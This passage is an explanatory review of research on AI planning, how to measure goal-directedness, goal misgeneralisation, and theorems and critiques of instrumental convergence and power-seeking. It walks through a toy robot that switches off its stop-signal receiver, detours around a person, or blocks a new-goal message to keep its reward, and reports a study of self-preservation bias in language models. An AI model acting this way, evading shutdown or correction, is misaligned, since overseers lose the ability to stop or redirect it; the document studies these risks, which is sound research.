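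Jung and colleagues also tried to steer the stories towards or away from events that change relationships. This worked in one model, OLMo, at high strengths, but failed in Gemma, where the probes had been most accurate. The OLMo result is ambiguous because they applied the steering at every token, which may have made the model write more about relationships as it went along without changing any plan for a later event.

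On this evidence, language models of moderate size do plan within their activations, but usually only a few words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen offer a plausible reason. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during pre-training, the training text still continues with "an", so the mistake doesn't carry over into later predictions. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output must continue from what it wrote, so it should benefit more from planning ahead. They also found that planning increased with model size. The models in these experiments are small compared with the leading ones of late 2026, so their short horizons are a poor guide to how far ahead the largest models plan. A model that reasons in writing can also put a long plan into its text without holding all of it in its activations.

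### When training instils the wrong goal

A network that has learned to plan also needs a goal, which may differ from the one its developers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

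The simplest example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the trained agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Only the coin earned points, so the agent scored badly even though the reward was correct. This distinguishes the problem from reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a flawed measure.

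It is not obvious which wrong goal the agent had learned. The part of the system that estimated the value of each situation gave its highest estimates when the agent stood at the wall that ends the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. The part that chose the actions had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

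More varied training helps, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. To vary the training in this way, developers must know which of its features happen to occur together, which is easy with one coin and much harder in a realistic task.

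In another game, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key that it must first collect. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already carried.

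Training on those levels could hardly have corrected this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) illustrates why with a version that has 3 keys and 10 chests. An agent that values keys for themselves collects them a little too early but still opens chests, so it gets nearly as much reward as one that values only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the first agent makes long detours and gets clearly less reward. Agents also collect keys earlier and more often than they open chests, which may make it easier to learn to value keys.

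A language model can show a similar attraction without any training on the game. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B grids in which a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, which now served no purpose, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always override that association.

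GPT-OSS-20B resembles the earlier agent only in part, and "distraction" describes its behaviour better than "misgeneralised goal". It still reached its goal in 98.9% of the runs with the useless key, so it had not replaced that goal with collecting keys. In a grid with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs, but doing so took no extra steps.

Neither result requires planning. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralisation can occur in a system that has learned no internal search, and a trained habit of heading for keys would produce the same detours. Planning would let the system pursue the wrong goal further, since a planner that valued keys could also look for ways around obstacles to reaching them.

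## How to tell whether a system pursues a goal

As Karnofsky remarked, one can fit a utility function to any behaviour, so watching the key-collecting agent play does not show whether it has a goal or only a habit.

### The twitching robot

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) describes a robot that constantly twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the robot does exactly what it would do anyway and 0 points for anything else, yet it is hard to think of anything the robot is trying to achieve.

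The example is meant to counter an inference that some people draw from coherence arguments, that advanced AI will pursue goals and will be dangerous if those goals are even slightly wrong. Suppose a system would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. Someone could repeat these trades until the system had no money left. Coherence arguments show that a system open to such certain losses could have done better, and that it avoids them by acting as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. A system much more intelligent than people would presumably correct any such mistake that people could notice, and so would act in this way.

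Shah accepts that such a system would look like a maximiser to us, but points out that the twitching robot does too. A description that fits every possible system cannot show that a particular one has a goal. Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent machine just to twitch, but this is a fact about the people who build machines and does not follow from the mathematics.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments still point to a pressure toward such behavior. The two positions are compatible. For instance, training that scores long-run results would tend to weed out systems that keep returning to where they started. But much of that effect would then depend on the choice of what to score.

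### Dennett's answer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, explain this with Dennett's example of a falling stone. Newton's laws directly predict the stone's parabolic path, whereas supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. Dennett calls explanation by physical laws the physical stance, and explanation by beliefs and desires the intentional stance.

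*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) applies the same idea to the twitching robot by comparing two programs that predict its behavior. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, computes the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the one that scores best on the robot's peculiar utility function. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the goal is a bad explanation of the behavior even though it fits.

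Shah objected in the discussion that this makes goals too easy to find. For many people without technical training, the best model they have of a laptop is that it wants something, but they don't need to worry that it will take over the world. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah notes that people once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods. People may therefore attribute a goal to something because they know little about how it works.

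One way to test whether a system pursues a goal is to check whether the goal predicts its behaviour in new circumstances. Shah gives the example of two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching through possible moves and the other by looking up moves in a table. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the goal of winning still predicts how the search program plays, but no longer predicts how the table program plays.

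### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's two stances into a calculation. They treat a system as either a device, which they describe by a rule from inputs to outputs, or an agent, which they describe by what it tries to achieve. Starting from even odds, they work out how probable the observed behaviour would be on each hypothesis. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

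*P*(agent | behaviour) = *P*(behaviour | agent) / [*P*(behaviour | agent) + *P*(behaviour | device)].

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move from what is directly in front of it and the direction it last moved, which allows about 280 trillion different rule tables. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, apart from occasional mistakes. The calculation averages over all the devices and all the agents, so neither side can win just by having one member that happens to fit. The odds, calculated from their results, were as follows:

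| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would probably not have reached it.

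The answer depends heavily on which agents the observer considers. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent always keeps the same goal, the odds favoured a device by about a trillion to one. When they allowed an agent to change its goal occasionally, the odds favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one. They accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

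The test also does not detect planning. Orseau and colleagues note that the move-proposing part of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, is entirely reactive when it plays without search. There is still strong reason to take the intentional stance toward it, because "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

### Scoring a single choice

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The calculation has four steps:

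1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese, and write it as a utility function.
2. For each level of success, from always missing the cheese to always getting it, find the most random behaviour that reaches that level. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
3. From these behaviours, pick the one that best predicts the real mouse.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a guess that gives every option the same chance.

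Accuracy here is the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the mouse's actual move. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, the best prediction uses the same *p*, and the score in bits is

1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. A mouse that goes there 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, one that goes there 80% of the time scores 0.28, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score falls steeply near the top because even rare mistakes by the mouse greatly lower the score of a confident prediction.

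A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because always avoiding the cheese is no more likely to happen by accident than always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign to such scores. A system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. When nobody knows what the goal might be, one can search many utility functions for the one that gives the highest score.

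This search could run into the same problem as the twitching robot, because any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only outcomes, such as getting the cheese, not actions. For the same reason, they consider scoring a language model on the text it writes uninformative.

They tested the measure in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square while the wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then kept the agent perfect but enlarged the goal area. Its score for reaching that area fell, because more ways of behaving would now have succeeded. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were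 its goal.

### What a thermostat would score

We can treat each of a thermostat's readings as a choice between on and off, with a room close to 70°F as the goal. A working thermostat always picks the option that moves the temperature the right way, so it scores 1 bit per choice, which is as high as any planner could score. But Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case in the agent–device comparison, because "keep the room near the set temperature" is about as simple a description as "if it is cold, switch on".

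Kenton and colleagues imagined an altered heater that cools the room. With this heater, the thermostat would pick the wrong option every time. Its behavior would be just as predictable, so its score would still be 1 bit, or −1 with the minus sign. A planner that knew about the change would leave the heater off and keep a score of +1.

A high score therefore shows that a goal predicts the behaviour well in the conditions tested. It does not show that the system would find another way to the same result, which is what separates a planner from a thermostat. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that changing the conditions might separate true goals from ones that only happened to fit the behaviour.

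### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might have little interest in cheese, or it might have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures mix up the two. (Everitt also worked on MacDermott's.) They propose to measure how far a system uses the abilities it has:

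goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to stack two blocks as high as possible. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 18 cm by using all its skill, but it reaches 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. A less skilled model that reached 17 cm, the most it could manage, would score 1.

The hard part is finding out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. To do this, Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the model on each part separately. In the stacking task, the model could measure each block any number of times, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. They first had the model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated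 to be tallest.

In a second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third task, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with the noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks.

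Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, even though the tasks were modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The shortfall was clearest when models had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times, but went ahead without doing so.

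The score also measured something different from skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement, so their scores were lower. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

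A low score has other possible explanations. A model may fail to see how the parts fit together, although this appears to have been rare in the logs. Developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. It would then be serving an aim that this method doesn't measure, because the method covers only the aim in the prompt. All eight models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Arghal and colleagues studied a related problem in their 2026 grid experiments and found that many of a model's wrong moves would have been right if its faulty map had been accurate.

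### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern odd cases, such as those involving a mouse in a grid. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese does no better than one that wanders about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants to reach the black hole.

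These cases are only a limited problem for such measures. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is 0 when no choice makes a difference, and they say that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves suggest that measuring goal-directedness relative to a system's ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could deal with such examples.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Experimenters can distinguish some of these goals by swapping the cheese for another food, but there is always a finer distinction they have not tested. The cliff experiment had the same problem, since "reach the goal area" and "reach its nearest squares" both fitted the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect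 an outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. In that case, the score alone cannot show whether the state is an end or only a means to the outcome.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the usual models contain only one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

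They are right that a score depends on the observer's choice of goals, options and surroundings, and Orseau et al. and MacDermott et al. largely accept this. The scores are still not arbitrary, because two observers who agree on those choices will calculate the same number. They can also check whether the goal they settled on predicts what the system does next.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for systems that act on a world model. In the paper's hypothetical example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned exactly how both treatments work in ordinary patients. A helps two in five and B helps three in five, so it prescribes B.

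The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Two in five patients already had healthy blood pressure, and the AI has learned that A works for half of these and B for all of them. It has never observed how the other three in five would respond with healthy blood pressure. Two world models fit all its experience equally well. Under the first, B would now help four in five patients and A only one in five. Under the second, A would help four in five and B only two in five. Nobody can tell from the AI's past decisions which model it has learned, and therefore which treatment it will choose.

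Sometimes an observer can still rule out a choice. Suppose instead that 90% of ordinary patients have healthy blood pressure, and that A works for 20% of them and B for 80%. Even if A helped all the other patients, it would help at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 28% of patients taking the second drug. B would help at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, even if it helped none of the others, so an AI with this goal will not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for a change of this kind, an observer can exclude a choice only when some alternative's worst case is better than that choice's best case. This happens more often when the new conditions are more like the old ones.

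These limits assume that the observer has watched the system in only one setting. They are consistent with the proof by Richens and colleagues that an experimenter can learn how reliable a button is from a robot's bets, because that experimenter could set the robot one goal after another. Testing in more varied conditions narrows the possibilities, and so does evidence from inside the network, such as the routes that researchers decoded from the Sokoban player. Bellot and colleagues conclude that designing or inferring a system's world model matters for safety, because past behaviour alone may not be enough to predict its next choice.

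### Practical signs

Goals become apparent when conditions change, so the most useful tests interfere with the system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes such tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store information about a goal and keep it stable.

One test is to block the system's usual route and see whether it finds another. Finding one is good evidence of a goal only if neither a designer nor the training data prepared the system for that obstacle. Brooks's first robot got away from a wall because it had a rule for when it was idle, and a large enough lookup table could contain a detour for every door in a building. The evidence is stronger if the system uses something it has never used before, as the planner did with the button beside the shut door.

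Persistence is weaker evidence of a goal. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks and made it collapse partway through. Models with higher scores on the main tasks mostly rebuilt it more readily, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. But the researchers warn that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, which would look like determination to measure a block accurately. Trying different methods after a failure is a better sign of a goal than repeating one method.

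The third sign is that the system responds to changes in the outcome. If the outcome loses its value, a goal-directed system should stop working for it, as the rats with little training did once the pellets made them ill. If the outcome moves, the system should follow it. A good test varies both the outcome and the means of reaching it, because a thermostat responds to its dial but not to a change in the heater.

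Researchers could test the agent that collected useless keys by closing its usual path to the keys and opening an unfamiliar one. If the agent took the new path, and stopped taking it after the researchers moved the keys, a goal of getting keys would predict its behaviour better than a habit of following familiar paths. If it kept pushing at the closed path, habit would be the better explanation.

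## Why a planner adopts subgoals nobody gave it

The planner at the shut door pressed a button nobody had told it to press, because its search found that doing so led to more points. An instrumental subgoal is something a system pursues only because it helps reach another goal. Opening a door is a harmless one, but the search handles every obstacle the same way, and a person's stop signal can also be an obstacle when it keeps a robot from reaching its dock.

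### The stop signal

Suppose the door is open again, so the robot can reach its dock in 3 steps. As before, arriving earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. This time a person may send a stop signal just before the robot arrives, and the robot's world model gives this a probability of 0.3. If the robot heads straight for the dock, it pays for 3 steps either way and collects the 10 points with probability 0.7, so the plan is worth

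0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4.

Now suppose the robot can spend one extra step making the signal ineffective, for example by switching off its radio receiver. It then takes 4 steps and is certain to arrive, which is worth

10 − 4 = 6.

The planner therefore switches off the receiver first, though it gets no points for staying on or for disobeying anyone. The stop signal lowers the value of the direct route only because a stopped robot does not reach the dock.

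If the probability of a stop is *p*, the direct route is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 3, while switching off the receiver first is worth 6 whatever *p* is. Switching it off is therefore better by 10*p* − 1, which is zero when *p* is 0.1. Below that probability, the direct route is worth more, and the robot leaves the receiver on. So a robot that people rarely stop may look obedient even though its goal gives the signal no weight. Someone who had watched it only under those conditions could not tell what it would do if people began to stop it more often.

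Designers could subtract points for disabling the signal, but the penalty needed rises with *p* and with the value of the goal. With *p* at 0.3, any penalty above 2 makes the direct route the better choice. If *p* rises to 0.6, the direct route is worth only 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1, and the penalty must exceed 5. If the dock were worth 100 points, the penalty at *p* = 0.3 would have to exceed 29. Designers who fix the penalty in advance therefore have to guess how much the robot will gain by disabling the signal.

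The penalty also applies only to the action the designers had in mind. The detour to the dock takes 5 steps. If nobody on that route can stop the robot, the detour is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points, compared with 4 for the direct route. A robot heavily penalized for touching its receiver would therefore leave the receiver alone and go around the person.

A myopic robot has no such incentive. It loses 1 point whether it switches off the receiver or takes the first step towards the dock, and the dock lies beyond its planning horizon, so it has no reason to prefer either action. A short horizon is therefore one possible remedy, but it also removes the robot's reason to head for the dock.

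As with the door button, the planner can switch off the receiver on its first trip, without first discovering the move by chance. It can do this only if its model includes the signal and what the receiver does.

### The same means for many ends

The calculation would be the same if we replaced the dock with any other outcome worth 10 points that the robot can bring about only while it is running. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom make a general argument using this kind of reasoning. As Gallow recounts in *Instrumental Divergence*, both expect an advanced AI to aim to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, even if we know nothing about its ultimate goals. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, because the same means serve many different ends.

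Bostrom argues that many different final goals would lead an AI to similar subgoals, and that a system of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. For example, an AI's only goal might be to calculate digits of π. More computers would help it, and people could get in its way, so Bostrom argues that it would often have reason to gather resources without limit and to remove potential threats.

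The same calculation can lead the robot to protect its current goal. Suppose that instead of stopping the robot, the person may send it a new destination, again with probability 0.3. Going elsewhere scores nothing under the robot's current reward, so the comparison is still 4 against 6 and the robot blocks the message. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals, because dropping a goal does not make the agent fail to take the means to any goal it still has. That may well be right about rationality, but this robot blocks the message because its search scores the future by its current goal, and it would do so whether or not rationality required it.

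*Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) limits the argument to systems with three properties. The systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world. And those models represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. To disable the signal, the robot needed the equivalents of the last two, a search and a model that contained the signal.

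Carlsmith worries that such systems would actively work to keep their power while people tried to take it back. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is terrible, but the damage is passive, as it was with Knight Capital's router. Carlsmith first put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, calling the estimate highly unstable, and raised it a year later to more than 10%.

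### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Whether most goals favour staying on is partly a mathematical question. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory to address it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and their core argument relies on counting.

Suppose a robot has to end up in one of *n* + 1 lasting states. One of them is "off", and the robot can reach the other *n* only by staying on. If each state has a different reward and the rewards are assigned at random, the highest reward is equally likely to be in any state, so staying on is best in *n* of every *n* + 1 cases.

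Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a minimal example based on the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or escape and finish with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Dying is best in two of them and escaping is best in four. If a survivor could reach 99 outcomes instead of two, escaping would be best in 99% of the possible assignments.

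Turner and colleagues prove similar results for environments in which the agent makes many moves. Roughly, if the futures open to the agent after action A include a relabelled copy of those open after action B, then A is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled rewards as B. Agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future therefore tend to avoid being shut down, because a shutdown state they cannot leave is only one of the many states where they could settle.

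The long horizon also matters. Suppose an agent must choose between "off" and a corridor leading to many rooms. If it counts only the next reward, it compares two rewards, and half of the shuffles favour "off". With a long horizon, it compares "off" with everything the corridor leads to.

### What the theorem means by power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

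Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the value of the state to an agent that acts as well as possible under the reward function *R*, and E is the average over many reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front turns a discounted sum of future rewards into an average per step.

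If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state has. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine places, all within one step of each other, the power would be 9/10. More options always increase power under this definition, but each new one adds less than the last.

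An action is power-seeking if it leads, on average, to states with more power than the alternative does. Power-seeking actions are not always optimal. In one of the paper's small examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because going through the more powerful state is a detour for those goals.

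Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their agents act optimally in a finite, fully observed environment, which no real system does. They only conjecture that agents with long horizons would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that designers do not choose rewards at random, but they think it may be hard to find a reward that creates no harmful incentive to seek power.

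### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent does not have to be optimal. It has to be retargetable, which means that changing an input such as its reward function would redirect it to a different outcome. Suppose each setting that sends the player into the ghost has *n* rearrangements that lead to escape, and no two of these settings share a rearrangement. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to escape as to death.

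Very simple procedures meet this condition. One of the paper's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. Another picks an outcome at random. A procedure that always runs into the ghost, whatever its input, does not meet the condition. So the theorem depends more on the range of available outcomes than on anything inside the agent, and it applies to some procedures that have no goal.

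An agent's skill matters when outcomes are hard to reach. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game of traps and treasure in which far more situations are possible outside the first room than inside it. The neural-network version of Q-learning that had mastered many Atari games could not learn to leave that room, so no choice of reward could have made it leave. A better algorithm that explored enough to find a sword three rooms away would stay in the first room if the key there had a higher reward than the sword, and would leave if the two rewards were swapped.

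Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to retarget, and that the systems they produce will therefore seek power more often. Still, developers want methods that are easy to retarget, because a method that can train a system for only one task is not much use.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments of this kind conflate three claims. The first is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, the second is that a wide range of agents would pursue power, and the third is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A prediction of catastrophe requires the third claim, but most of the arguments support the first.

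The second claim does not follow from the first because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. The third claim does not follow from the second either. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few try to take over the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that nation-states seek power but do not necessarily destroy their rivals, since they may give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

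For the robot, a second value of this kind works like the penalty for disabling the signal. A robot that cared enough about remaining under human control would leave its receiver on. Thorstad is therefore right that an action's usefulness does not determine whether an agent takes it. But the second value has to outweigh 10*p* − 1, which rises with the chance of being stopped and with the value of the goal.

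The usual reply is that advanced AI systems will probably be misaligned and so lack the values that restrain people. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly a threat to humanity. The argument works only if systems give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it outweighs everything else.

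Thorstad doubts that language models will turn out like this, because they understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone alive tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests, the mistake the game-playing agent made in Langosco and colleagues' experiments.

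A model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of what it does. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' grids did sometimes take a detour for a useless key, but this was a minor lapse. Thorstad has better support for the claim that no known case of a misgeneralised goal is nearly as severe as the catastrophic argument requires.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also attacks the counting argument directly. He imagines that designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, which the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If there are 9 states outside Dreamland and 91 inside it, the highest of the shuffled rewards is inside in 91 of every 100 cases. By the reasoning used to show that most agents avoid shutdown, most should now enter Dreamland.

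A defender of the theorem then has two options. One is to accept the result, which gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that the 91 states are much alike and value them about equally. That is more plausible, but it means the number of states is little help in predicting what the agent will do, and the same problem applies to the original count of one "off" state against many others.

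I would not expect any real agent to fall for Dreamland, and Thorstad does not expect it either.

The example shows that the count depends on how a modeller divides the world into states, which is a weakness of the theorem. This weakness doesn't affect the stop-signal calculation. The robot earns its 10 points only at the dock, so every state in Dreamland is worth nothing to it, however many there are.

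### What shuffled rewards say about real agents

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most shuffles of those numbers would make it avoid shutdown. The shuffles matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

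Thorstad compares this with choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Someone might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but does not make this person more likely to commit one. An AI with a reasonable ability to learn values, trained in reasonable conditions, might likewise be unlikely to acquire the shuffled values.

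*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), which Thorstad lists among the theorem's successors, offers a partial reply. It considers only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, it shows that an agent with such a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, because the training rewards don't determine what the agent values there. The dispute then depends on whether goals vary randomly in new situations. The example of the agent that collected useless keys suggests that a goal can be wrong yet still close to the intended one, since keys were closely connected with the chests the agent was meant to open.

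A simpler reply does not rely on random goals. Developers choose tasks because they want something done, and a system that is off cannot repair a program or deliver a parcel. The goals they try to instil are therefore more likely than random ones to require the system to keep running. This supports the view that planners will have some reason to avoid being stopped, but it does not show how far they would go to avoid it.

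### Gallow's random desires

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random desires, and asks what would follow. Gallow assigns a random number to every complete way the world could go, independently of the others, to represent how much Sia desires it. Sia then does whatever best satisfies those desires.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but few try to become one, because the effort and the risk of failure are too great. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it acquired resources first.

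Gallow proves that, for any two courses of action, an agent with random desires is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. When there are more than two options, the agent is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

In Gallow's example of the second bias, Sia can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead it to choose *a*. That gives three possible histories, each equally likely to be the one Sia likes best. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three, so there is a two-thirds chance that it will keep them.

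The third bias comes from a similar count. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine later prizes. Today's prize is its favourite in only one case out of ten, so it usually waits. But a preference for having more choices can work against survival. If a safe option ends the game, while a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice if Sia survives, most random desires favour playing. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

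Much depends on what random desires can be about. Sia may care about any detail of history, including whether it paused calculating π to seize more computers. The agents in Turner and colleagues' model care only about which states they visit, and the robot cares only about the dock and the number of steps. The narrower a system's concerns, the more likely it is to treat everything else, including a stop signal, only as a means or an obstacle.

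A first step can also be likely even when no plan that begins with it is more likely than the alternatives to be best. In the game with ten prizes, "wait, then take the second prize" is no more likely to beat "take the first prize" than to lose to it. But waiting is the best first move in nine cases out of ten, because nine plans begin with it. Gaining resources could be a common first step for the same reason. In an online discussion, Gallow conceded that more plans begin by gaining resources, but pointed out that these plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger.

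### Do language models protect themselves?

The theorems don't establish how existing systems behave. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 23 language models favour themselves when someone proposes to replace them. The researchers looked for inconsistent advice rather than asking each model whether it wants to survive, because developers may have trained it to say no.

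The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company compares two AI systems on three to five standard tests. The newer system always had the higher average, typically by about 2 percentage points and at most by 5. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same scores, once in the role of the system already in use and once in the role of the proposed replacement. A model might reasonably recommend against switching for a small improvement, but it should then do so in both roles. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, and switching when it was the new one.

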